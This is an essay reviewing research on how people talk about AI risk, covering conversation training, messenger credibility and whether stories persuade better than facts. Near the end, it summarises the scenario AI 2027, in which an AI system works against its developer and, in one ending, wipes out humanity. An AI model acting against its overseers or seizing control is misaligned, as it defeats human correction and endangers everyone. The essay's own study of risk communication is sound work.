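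A month later, 622 people completed the follow-up survey. Those who had taken the climate course were less likely to call such a conversation difficult to start, with odds 0.62 times those of the control group. They were no more likely to have had one in the past month. The odds ratio was 0.85, and the data were compatible with values from 0.57 to 1.27, so the course may have had no effect on the amount of talk, or slightly raised or reduced it. With about 310 people in each group, Lehr's formula suggests the trial could reliably detect only a large rise, such as from 25% to a little over 35%.

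The course's task was hard, because asking a friend to write to a politician is more awkward than remarking on a hot summer. A month later, only half of those who took it could correctly say which training they had received. But satisfaction was high, and 80% had felt prepared to talk. If Dayton and colleagues had stopped measuring at the end of the session, as many studies of AI messages do, the course would have looked like a success.

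Lack of training may not be what keeps most people from talking about climate change. *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage* found that 23% of respondents discussed it with family and friends several times a month or more, while 58% would be willing to talk to friends about it if someone trained them. When a similar question didn't mention training, 35% were very willing and another 46% somewhat willing.

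The online course may have lacked an occasion for conversation. High school students left the assembly with friends who had just seen the same thing, and a smoker's family sees the same advertisements as the smoker. Dayton's participants finished the course alone at a screen, and nobody around them had watched the videos. Confidence and a friendly listener probably make a conversation possible, but something still has to prompt it. Dayton and colleagues suggest text or email reminders with easy ways to begin.

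### Would this work for AI?

A science museum could test whether this works for AI risk by training its staff to explain the subject, holding their presentations on randomly chosen days, and asking visitors a month later whether they had discussed it with anyone. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 visitors per group by Lehr's formula, and more in practice because people who attend the same presentation tend to give similar answers. The aquarium researchers surveyed several times that number. Nobody seems to have run such a trial for AI, so for now the case for borrowing from climate and health communication depends on how similar those subjects are to AI risk.

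An explanation of how carbon dioxide traps heat will still be right in twenty years, but advice about AI can go out of date within months. People learned to spot fake pictures by counting the fingers, for example, but the trick soon stopped working. Someone who repeats last year's explanation to a better-informed person risks looking ignorant, which is what Geiger and Swim's students feared. Trainers could reduce the problem by teaching what changes slowly, for instance that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out each behaviour, so they cannot fully predict what a system will do.

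Disagreement among experts is a more serious obstacle. In Goldberg's study, conversation changed minds largely by teaching people that scientists agree, but there is no such agreement about AI. Many leading researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but a person who looks into the subject after a conversation will soon find others who reject it, and may come away less worried. Disagreement might also make the subject easier to raise, because people can ask a colleague what they think of the argument without having to defend a scientific position, and can admit to being unsure, as many others are. No study has shown which effect is stronger.

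People also lack a shared vocabulary for AI risk. One person may use the term to mean students cheating with AI, while the listener thinks of killer robots. Climate educators could compare greenhouse gases to a blanket, which worked partly because even a child could picture it. Few descriptions of how people might lose control of AI are as easy to picture.

AI should be politically easier to discuss than climate change, at least in the United States, where worry about AI does not yet follow party lines. Dayton's trained participants most often reported difficulty convincing people with opposing beliefs, which 10% mentioned. The advantage may not last, since the parties drifted apart on climate change over many years. People who agree that AI is risky may also disagree about what the government should do about it.

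People also encounter AI more directly than melting ice. Around half of US adults use chatbots, and a strange answer on someone's phone can start a conversation in a way that a rise in average temperature cannot. Dayton's course may have lacked this kind of occasion to talk. But everyday use makes some risks easier to discuss than others. A made-up fact or a threatened job is easy to point to, while there are few examples of loss of control that a family can look at together. People who depend on a chatbot at work may also take a warning about AI as criticism of them, as frequent flyers may when people discuss emissions.

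A risk may also be easier to discuss when listeners can do something about it. An antismoking campaign asks people to quit, and the aquarium training taught educators to suggest action by communities. In the discussion at STEM for All, another contributor said that most visitors wanted to know what would make a real difference, and knew that it had to be more than changing light bulbs. Even with climate change, 4% of the people Dayton and colleagues trained reported feeling that they could make no difference. A parent who brings up the loss of control over AI at dinner can expect to be asked what anyone at the table can do about it, and may avoid the subject if they have no answer.

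## Does it matter who delivers the warning?

A family may take the same warning about AI quite differently depending on whether it comes from a Nobel laureate, the head of an AI company, a YouTuber or a daughter who heard about it at school. A messenger is the person or body from whom an audience hears a message. Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy the audience takes that messenger to be. An audience can rate a messenger high on one and low on the other. For example, a pesticide maker's chief chemist probably knows more about the product than anyone else in the room, but few people would accept the chemist's word that it is harmless.

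### Oppenheimer, Pravda and a gossip columnist

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes a classic experiment in a Yale University history class. Students gave their opinions on four current controversies and, five days later, read a short article on each. The same article ended with a respected name for some students and a dubious one for others. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine gave its source as either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% rated trustworthy.

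Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student's opinion moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted those in which it moved away. The net shift was 23.0% for the respected sources and 6.6% for the dubious ones. Readers learned about the same amount from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the questions in a factual quiz correctly. The shift in opinion varied a lot across the four topics. Oppenheimer moved a net 36% of his readers and Pravda a net 0%, but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than the business magazine *Fortune* (16.7% against 12.9%). That reversal could be chance, since each name had only about 30 readers, or students may have thought a film columnist knew about cinemas.

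Four weeks later, the students had come to accept much of what they had first discounted because it came from dubious sources. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that people remember an argument but stop associating it with its source. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, later research found the effect weaker and less reliable than psychologists had believed, though a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín confirmed that it occurs under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about a message when they first receive it.

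How trustworthy a messenger seems also depends on what they argue. People expect a politician speaking to environmentalists to praise environmental protection, because votes depend on it. According to Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), if the politician takes the other side, listeners infer that the case must have been strong enough to overcome self-interest, and they find the speaker more trustworthy and the message more valid. The benefit seems limited. In another experiment, people who testified against their own side were more persuasive than people with an obvious bias, but no more persuasive than neutral sources. Speaking against one's own interest may simply remove a suspicion of bias that neutral sources don't face.

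The heads of AI companies are less convincing messengers of this kind than they first appear, because a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. Several of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which, in the words of Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, "slotted their own product alongside smallpox and thermonuclear exchange". When an Anthropic employee wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", many people took the post for either a blunder or "fear marketing" shortly before the company's stock market launch, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A warning is harder to explain as marketing when it comes from a researcher who resigned, and gave up a salary, to make it.

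### Whom people say they trust about AI

Company leaders start with very little public trust. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of US adults did not trust them at all, 29% did not trust them much, and only 3% trusted them a lot.

In Bryson Gillette's poll of 2,000 US adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Independent technology journalists and AI researchers at non-profit organisations also did well. However, people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the poll.

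One in five adults trusted nobody. This answer was most common among people who had never used AI (35%), but 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact also gave it. These concerned people have the strongest reason to bring AI up, yet many of them have no authority whose word they would accept or pass on to a sceptical relative.

A messenger can come first in such a ranking without being much trusted. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of US adults to rate scientists on 13 qualities, each from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable. Four of the qualities bear most directly on credibility.

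| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

AI scientists trail climate scientists by only 0.18 points on competence but by 0.65 on trustworthiness. People mostly accept that AI scientists know their subject but are less sure about their motives. The ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans had started using AI.

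AI researchers top one survey and do badly in another, perhaps because the surveys describe them differently. "AI scientists" may suggest the people who build the systems, whereas "AI researchers at universities" sounds more independent. The low score for unintended consequences also means something different for AI scientists than it would for, say, vaccine scientists. People who think AI scientists are careless about the effects of their work already agree with much of the warning, and may listen readily to a scientist who admits the problem.

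Political loyalty affects these judgements less than it does for other sciences. Walter and colleagues combined the 13 ratings and found that liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists. But Eom and colleagues found partisan differences in how much people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. They also found that worry doesn't depend on respect for science. Among people who gave science the least authority, 52.9% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48.4% of those who gave it the most.

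### The same words from a different speaker

To test whether trust changes minds, researchers have to attribute the same message to different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did. The Existential Risk Observatory's early surveys couldn't isolate the effect of trust because their clips of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking differed in content as well as speaker.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closer to testing this. The researchers wrote one short text about how AI could help the environment, such as by saving energy in buildings, and another about the electricity it consumes and the carbon it emits. Each text had two versions, one from a scientist and one from a journalist. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to one of the four versions or to a control group that read nothing.

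Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group averaged 8.5. The critical text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised them by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Changing the messenger therefore changed the effect by two points at most.

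Brodeur and colleagues also asked about regulation, subsidies, household appliances and plans to use AI. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of these outcomes, whether people would prefer a fridge with AI in it (p = 0.036). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in 28, and the study had more than a dozen outcomes, so this result is probably due to chance.

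The sample was large enough to make a big messenger effect unlikely. With roughly 430 people in each group, Lehr's formula suggests that the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. But the two messengers were similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on the authority of science, and neither speaker was a distrusted source like Pravda. A comparison between a scientist and an AI company's press office might have given a different result. However, an earlier experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, and again only the content mattered.

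The AI experiment included no questions about conversation, but one result may be relevant. Every version of the text made people feel less informed about AI and the environment than the control group, by 3.7 to 5.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that participants had not previously compared AI's benefits with its drawbacks. Geiger and Swim's students were reluctant to raise climate change when they expected to look incompetent. An article might therefore leave its readers more worried but less willing to say so, whoever wrote it.

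In a smaller experiment, *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 students in China fake posts hostile to AI from the social network Weibo. Half the posts came from accounts that looked expert and half from accounts that did not, and the wording was either mild or highly emotional. After each post, students rated how useful AI seemed and how easy to use, on scales from 1 to 7. Surprisingly, they rated AI slightly more useful after posts from expert-looking accounts than after posts from the other accounts (4.77 against 4.58), and more useful after emotional posts than after mild ones (4.83 against 4.52).

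Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrust experts and lean toward the opposite view. A simpler possibility is that students took an expert's alarm as a sign that the technology works, since people can think a technology both useful and dangerous. The "experts" also included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI products, so students may have been thinking of how enthusiastic such accounts usually are. The differences were small, about a fifth to a third of a point, and the participants were all students.

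The same experiment measured anxiety about AI, which is closer to concern about risk. Emotional posts made students more anxious regardless of who wrote them. Milder posts caused less anxiety when they came from experts than when they came from non-experts, so a calm expert may reassure people even while warning them.

### Quoting the experts

People who aren't experts often appeal to expert opinion by saying that many scientists are worried. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tested this and other arguments in four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate, so the polls measured whether beliefs changed within minutes.

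In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst, and estimates fell among those who read it. A reader of the results pointed out that this was probably because the text put the experts' own estimate at around 5%. Participants across the polls had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so most of them had good reason to lower their estimate if they trusted the experts.

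Even the more alarmed experts might have this effect on some listeners. Axios reports Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, which is also below the participants' average. A worried person who quotes that figure may be surprised to reassure a friend who had privately assumed something worse. Asking for the friend's guess first would avoid the surprise.

The ranking of the arguments deserves little weight. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, so if a third of them changed their estimates, its rank depended on about 15 people. The eleven arguments also included an irrelevant one, that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. An early round is more relevant to conversation because each argument came with counterarguments, much as it would if someone raised it with a sceptical colleague. In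 that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did neither.

### Children and other people close to home

A twelve-year-old has little expertise on the climate, but parents generally believe that their child has no hidden motive. Lawson et al. (2019), in *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, tested whether children could change their parents' minds. They randomly assigned 15 middle school teachers in coastal North Carolina to teach a climate course or serve as controls. Pupils in the course, aged 10 to 14, did four classroom activities and a local field project, and interviewed their parents about how the weather had changed. The course reached parents only through their children.

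The researchers surveyed 238 families before and after the course, over two school years, and measured concern on a scale from −8 to 8. Concern rose in both groups, but by an average of 4.29 points more among parents whose children had taken the course. Concern increased most among fathers and conservative parents, who had started out least concerned, and daughters influenced their parents more than sons did.

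The trial is smaller than it looks because the researchers randomised teachers, and there were only 15. The results on political views cover 196 parents on the course side but only 92 on the control side, although the two sides had almost the same number of class groups (11 and 12). If families on the course side were more likely to fill in the surveys, the two sets of parents may have differed in other ways.

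The interview is the most interesting part of the design for everyday talk because it gave each child a reason to start a conversation. Adults who finished Dayton's online course alone had no such reason. Parents' concern rose more in families that discussed climate change more. Lawson et al. treated discussion as an explanation for concern rather than as an outcome, so we can't tell from the trial how much extra talk the course produced or whether it lasted.

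Adults may not respond more strongly to a message just because it comes from a child. *Novel approach to delivering pro-environmental messages significantly shifts norms and motivation* (Frantz, Petersen and Lucaites, 2021) reports three experiments in which adults watched a slideshow of photographs and short quotations about the environment, with the same words shown beside either children or adults. In the first two experiments, people who saw the slideshow expressed more concern and more commitment to act than people who did not, but the children were generally no more effective than the adults and sometimes less so. In the third, some viewers lived in Oberlin, Ohio, the town in the photographs, and children still had no advantage. Local viewers recognised few of the people in the slides, so the children were strangers to most of them.

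The two studies are consistent if the effect depends on the listener's relationship with the messenger. The parents in North Carolina heard about the climate from their own children, at home, and could reply. People watching a stranger's child on a screen have no such relationship and can't reply.

Children might influence their parents even more on AI than on climate, because parents may think that a teenager who uses chatbots every day knows more about them than they do. A teenager who relies on a chatbot for homework and still says it worries them is speaking against their own interest. But experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a school that tried to change parents' views this way would face a harder objection than a climate course does. Some parents would reasonably resent a lesson designed to persuade them through their children.

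### Do "nerdy white men" put people off?

One person in a discussion of AI polling suggested that warnings about AI fail with much of the public because "nerdy white men" deliver most of them, which leads others to conclude that people like themselves aren't worried. This is plausible. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that Americans come to know scientists mainly through news and entertainment, and that entertainment usually portrays scientists as white men, sometimes with mixed motives.

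A researcher who works on the polls replied that if male messengers made women feel the subject was not for them, women should be less worried than men. But in several surveys, women were more likely to expect harm from AI and to support regulation and a pause in development. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern, with 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men calling AI very or extremely risky for society. The person who had raised the idea accepted the researcher's argument.

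The reply is a good but incomplete answer about concern. Women might be more worried for other reasons and become even more worried if they heard the warning from other women. The reply also covered gender but not race, and it did not address whether people talk about AI risk, where the original idea is probably stronger. A woman can be very worried about AI and still think of it as a subject for men who work in software, and so leave it to them at a party. She would be misjudging who else is worried, the same kind of mistake that Geiger and Swim found among students.

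Experiments would give better evidence, but there are few of them. According to *Public perception of scientists*, previous research gives a limited basis for judging which characteristics cause the public to trust a scientist. The polling researcher agreed that it would be straightforward to test who delivers AI warnings best. Several presenters could read the same script, and listeners could then say how worried they were and whether their own friends would talk about it.

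### Why trust surveys and experiments disagree

People in surveys report very different levels of trust in university researchers and company bosses, but changing the speaker has so far had little effect in experiments on AI. This is partly due to the choice of speakers. Hovland and Weiss found a large effect when they paired sources 64 to 92 percentage points apart in trust, whereas Brodeur and colleagues compared two respectable professions. Surveys cover the full range from professors to chief executives, and respondents think about the source because the questions mention nothing else.

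Attention probably matters as well. Chaiken (1980) contrasts people who work through a message's arguments with people who make little effort and rely on easier clues, such as who is speaking. Participants in a survey experiment have a short text in front of them and little else to do, and Brodeur and colleagues dropped those who failed to pay attention. Someone who half-hears a warning on the radio while cooking is more like the people they dropped, so the speaker's identity may count for more with that listener than it did in the experiment.

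An experiment also puts the message in front of people, so it can't show whether they would have chosen to listen. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A single video that it paid another YouTuber to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The familiar presenters each brought about 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel. Views don't show that people went on to discuss the risks, and people who follow a presenter may differ from everyone else, as did those who chose to attend the Harvard talk. But in Bryson Gillette's survey, too, people got their information about AI mostly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, not from the universities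 they trusted most.

Finally, the original source of a warning tends to get lost as people repeat it. If scepticism about a source fades within weeks, as it did at Yale, then by the time someone mentions a warning to a colleague, it may have become "I read somewhere that AI could get out of control". The colleague doesn't know which scientist or journalist the warning came from, so has to judge the person repeating it.

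## Do stories work better than technical explanations?

As a warning about AI passes from person to person, it often loses its source, and people repeat only what they remember. That might favour stories, or narratives, which present a message as events that happen to particular characters. In 2020, for example, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. His arrest is easier to bring up over lunch than a technical description of the same risk, such as that the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, which doesn't mention a particular person. Researchers have mostly studied a separate question, which is whether stories change minds.

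### From attention to retelling

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) point out in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* that people tend to avoid messages that contradict their opinions, but may watch a drama for pleasure and take in its message along the way. Someone who would skip an article on biased software may still want to know why the police came for Williams.

A good story absorbs the reader, an effect psychologists call transportation. The reader pictures the arrest and wonders how Williams will get out of it. Many readers also identify with him, seeing events from his side and feeling some of what he would feel. Audiences also learn how to behave by watching characters they like. A film in which a worried father asks awkward questions about AI could show viewers how to ask them.

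Absorption in a story should make readers less likely to counter-argue. A reader who is told that the software is unreliable can easily object that police also make mistakes without it, or that it will improve. According to the theory, people raise such objections when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and a gripping plot distracts them from the attempt.

Stories help conversation mainly because a plot is easy to retell. Each event leads to the next, so a person who remembers one event can usually reconstruct the rest. Experiments on memory support part of this. Participants received either a statistic about an imaginary product's reviews or a story about a single review, then guessed whether a randomly chosen review was positive. At first, statistics moved the guesses by about 20 percentage points and stories by about 18. A day later, the effect of the statistics had shrunk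 to about five points and that of the stories to about 12.

Someone who reads an article may therefore remember only its story a day later. But the participants didn't tell anyone about the products, so the experiments don't show that people pass on the stories they remember. In an account of the research published by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, the researchers also warn that an unrepresentative story can leave people with lasting misperceptions.

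### How much difference does a story make?

Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) pooled experiments that compared people who received a story with people who didn't. Exposure to a story had a correlation of .17 with beliefs that matched it, .19 with attitudes and .17 with intentions, which are differences of between a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation. The correlation with behaviour was higher, at .23, but came from only five studies with 978 people. Results were mixed on whether true stories work better than invented ones.

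*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis limited to health that covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, found a much smaller effect, with a correlation of only .063. Stories had a significant effect in audio and video but not in print, the format most AI experiments have used.

The largest analysis, by Rahmani and colleagues, covered 77 experimental comparisons involving films, television, radio dramas and podcasts. In 63 of them, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. In the other 14, it received the same information without a story. The table gives the average advantage of the story in standard deviations.

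| Outcome | Story against nothing, or an unrelated message | Story against the same information without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.316 | 0.008 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.444 |
| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Perceived norms | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| All outcomes | 0.236 | 0.231 |

The first column gives good evidence that stories persuade, except on norms (what people think others do or approve of). The second column compares stories with explanations, and none of its figures is statistically significant. The figure for attitudes is large, but it is compatible with anything from −0.541 to 1.429. Fourteen comparisons are probably too few to give a reliable average. Taken at face value, the bottom row would imply that plain information does almost nothing, since stories beat it by about as much as they beat saying nothing.

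Another meta-analysis, also of 14 studies, did find that stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages, both immediately and after a delay, but it found no difference for beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, which pools experiments on health, concludes that statistics have more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories have more influence on intentions. The three analyses disagree about attitudes, but none found that stories change beliefs more than other messages do. A story may therefore do little to convince a sceptic that AI could escape human control, but it might make someone who half believes it want to act. None of the analyses measured conversation as a separate outcome.

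Two further results from Rahmani and colleagues are discouraging for everyday talk. First, the average effect was 0.322 in laboratory experiments but only 0.112, and not statistically significant, in field experiments. Families watching at home are more like the field, since nobody makes them watch to the end. Second, the effect on norms was tiny. This matters because people often stay silent when they wrongly assume that others disagree, and a drama may change viewers' opinions about AI without changing what they believe their neighbours think.

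Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main strength of stories is that more people choose to watch them. In one study, participants found a drama about cervical cancer screening more interesting and enjoyable than an instructional film about it. None of the experiments comparing the two kinds of message let people choose what to watch, so this remains a guess.

### Testing stories about AI

The largest experiment with stories about AI tested them on politicians. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They registered their plans in advance and assigned the emails at random. Some offices received a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others received expert information with a fact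 sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised economic competition or ethics.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, and registration for and attendance at a webinar for legislators. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a story and 28% higher among those that received expert information. Ethics interested legislators as much as competition did. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage with either kind of message.

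The six-point gap between stories and expert information is too small to show that stories worked better. If 10% of the control group engaged, for example, the two increases would give rates of 13.4% for stories and 12.8% for expert information. By Lehr's formula, a reliable test of that difference would need about 50,000 offices in each group. The experiment does show that a story can match expert information on a technical subject, with an audience that might be expected to prefer facts. But legislators who click on a link are showing curiosity, and may not agree with what they read or mention it to a colleague.

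Another experiment tested how the vividness of an account of AI harm affects concern about AI risks. The researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia and measured their concern before and after they read one short text. The texts covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each topic had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. ChatGPT drafted the texts, and the researchers edited them to keep the versions consistent.

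Every text raised concern, and those about individual victims raised it significantly more. Readers also rated the victims' stories as more vivid, which statistically explained their greater effect. The advantage could still be modest, since Lehr's formula suggests that a study with roughly 900 readers per version would usually detect a difference as small as about 0.13 standard deviations.

The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in the future. The others came from news reports. This suggests that an imagined victim can be enough to dramatise existential risk, which campaigners often say is hard to do because it has no victims yet. It is less clear whether campaigners should use one. The researchers mentioned the television series *Chernobyl*, which may have made people too afraid of nuclear power, and declined to say whether raising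 concern about AI was good. A reader of their summary argued that concern is a useful measure only if people come away understanding something true.

Stories about AI don't always do well. In a test of 18 messages about AI risk, a storytelling message scored badly, perhaps partly because many readers see AI as more of a danger to society than to themselves.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to close that kind of gap by having people write stories about themselves. Their system uses AI but has not been tried on AI risk. A participant answers questions about their life, and the system writes the opening of a story in which an event such as a cyberattack on satellites disrupts that person's day. The participant continues the story for about six minutes, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. One control group read an expert-written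 story about the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

The researchers ran the experiment with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and 894 on satellite security. People who wrote about their own lives felt closer to the risk than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their policy attitudes also shifted more, by 0.16 and 0.54. Effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, and many people know little about AI.

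The comparison was not perfectly even, because the science funding stories differed in their events as well as their characters. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist, while the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured. Still, the results raise a doubt about the role of transportation, or being absorbed in a story. Feeling close to the risk explained much of the change in attitudes, while transportation explained almost none of it independently. That is encouraging for everyday talk, because anyone can describe how something might affect the person they are talking to, even without a novelist's skill.

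### Exchanging stories in conversation

In all these experiments, people read or wrote alone. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have studied what happens when people tell each other stories face to face. *Durably reducing transphobia* describes an experiment in South Florida in which canvassers went door to door and talked to residents for about ten minutes each. The conversations encouraged people to see things from a transgender person's point of view and reduced prejudice for at least three months.

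The effects in later experiments were small. According to PoliSciData, three trials that the two researchers published in 2020, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, found effects of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. The first effect lasted at least four months. If half of the people who had no such conversation held a favourable view, an effect of 0.08 would mean that about 53% of those who had one did. Canvassers who knock on thousands of doors may find that worthwhile, but someone who tells one story to a relative is unlikely to see a change.

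These conversations combined several techniques, so nobody knew which of them worked. Canvassers told stories about people in the group, asked residents about people they knew in it, and asked them to recall times when they had been treated unfairly. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) describes three field studies that left out some of these techniques. Conversations without the two kinds of question worked just as well, so hearing about another person's experience was enough to produce a lasting change.

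A worried person who wants to talk about AI could find this reassuring, because telling a story takes less skill than drawing one out of somebody else. A woman whose mother sent money to a scammer who used a cloned voice could say what happened. The finding is harder to apply to loss of control, which nobody has lived through. The closest equivalent may be the experience of someone who worked on AI and resigned, who can at least describe what frightened them.

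Stories also seem to work unusually well on prejudice. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other outcomes, although the difference was only marginally significant. A story about an immigrant can make a listener feel warmer towards immigrants, but a story about a chatbot has no comparable group. Kalla and Broockman also measured the effect of conversations on attitudes, but did not test whether residents later repeated the stories to anyone.

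Personal stories may make a disagreement easier to live with even when they change nobody's mind. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment on local civic issues in which accounts built on people's experiences won more respect and trust than accounts made up mostly of opinions, but did not change readers' positions. Respect is close to the fifth outcome considered here, the comfort and quality of talk. The stories were summaries written by AI, and several participants were upset when they found out. Some readers would probably react the same way if they learned that a chatbot had written a moving story about the dangers of AI.

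### A documentary and a scenario

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary released in US cinemas in March 2026, uses most of the steps described above. According to Screen Anarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026), the director, Daniel Roher, interviews more than 30 experts and company leaders, but the film centers on his anxiety about the world his unborn son will live in. Viewers who know nothing about AI can identify with a nervous father-to-be who asks what the experts mean.

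People who saw *The AI Doc* mostly liked it. Rotten Tomatoes reports 89% approval among 53 critics and 87% among audiences. But few people went. According to The Numbers, the film opened in 786 cinemas, took $646,020 in its first weekend and reached $1.27 million after two weeks. If the average ticket cost $12, about 106,000 people had seen it by then. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about climate change, took about 19 times as much in the United States.

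The film reached Netflix, Amazon Prime and YouTube in September, making it conveniently available to hundreds of millions of people, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). It did not make Netflix's worldwide list of the ten most-watched English-language films that week, on which *Shrek* placed tenth with 2.2 million views, according to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). This is weak evidence of low interest, because Netflix did not offer the documentary in every country and people could also watch it elsewhere.

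"I had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact," Roher said in a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times in September. That month, about half a year after the premiere, friends and family started calling him more often to ask about the risks, when a departing Anthropic researcher's warning was widely covered in the news. The film may have made him the obvious person to call, but it doesn't seem to have prompted the calls.

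The film did draw in at least one person who had avoided the subject. In *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, a writer for Upworthy admits to "blissfully burying my head in the sand" about AI until a picture with the words "What is AI?" appeared on Netflix. The writer clicked and watched to the end. One viewer proves little, but Rahmani and colleagues suspect stories have this advantage.

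The film's supporters also wanted it to start conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founders appear in it, offers a discussion guide on its page for *The AI Doc*. Co-founder Tristan Harris compared the film with *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'* quotes Harris as saying that 100 million Americans watched the drama "at the same time". The timing probably mattered as much as the plot, because people could assume at work the next morning that their colleagues had seen it too. People who find a documentary on a streaming service one by one have to explain it before they can discuss it.

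The best-known written story about AI risk is *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that speed up its research. The company finds evidence that one of the systems is working against it, and its leaders must decide whether to carry on. In one ending, the company races ahead and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and people survive.

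*AI 2027* reached some powerful readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Nobody seems to have tested how it affects ordinary readers. It has hardly any individual characters to identify with, so it may depend less on sympathy than on cause and effect. That should make it easy to retell, and its two endings let the teller ask listeners what they would have done. The dates are a weakness, because if events run late, people who heard the story may dismiss the reasoning along with the schedule.

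### Does a killer-robot plot make the risk sound like fiction?

Critics of such stories often complain that they sound like science fiction. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* argues that the documentary makes extreme views look reasonable, and mentions that many reviewers found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Even the Upworthy writer, who was frightened by the film, said the main danger was not the one in scary sci-fi movies.

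The research on stories gives this complaint only limited support. Rahmani and colleagues found almost the same average effect for dramas made to entertain, including films such as *The Hunger Games* (0.241), as for dramas made to educate (0.233). In the experiment on vividness, the invented story about the future did best. People can apparently learn from stories they know are invented.

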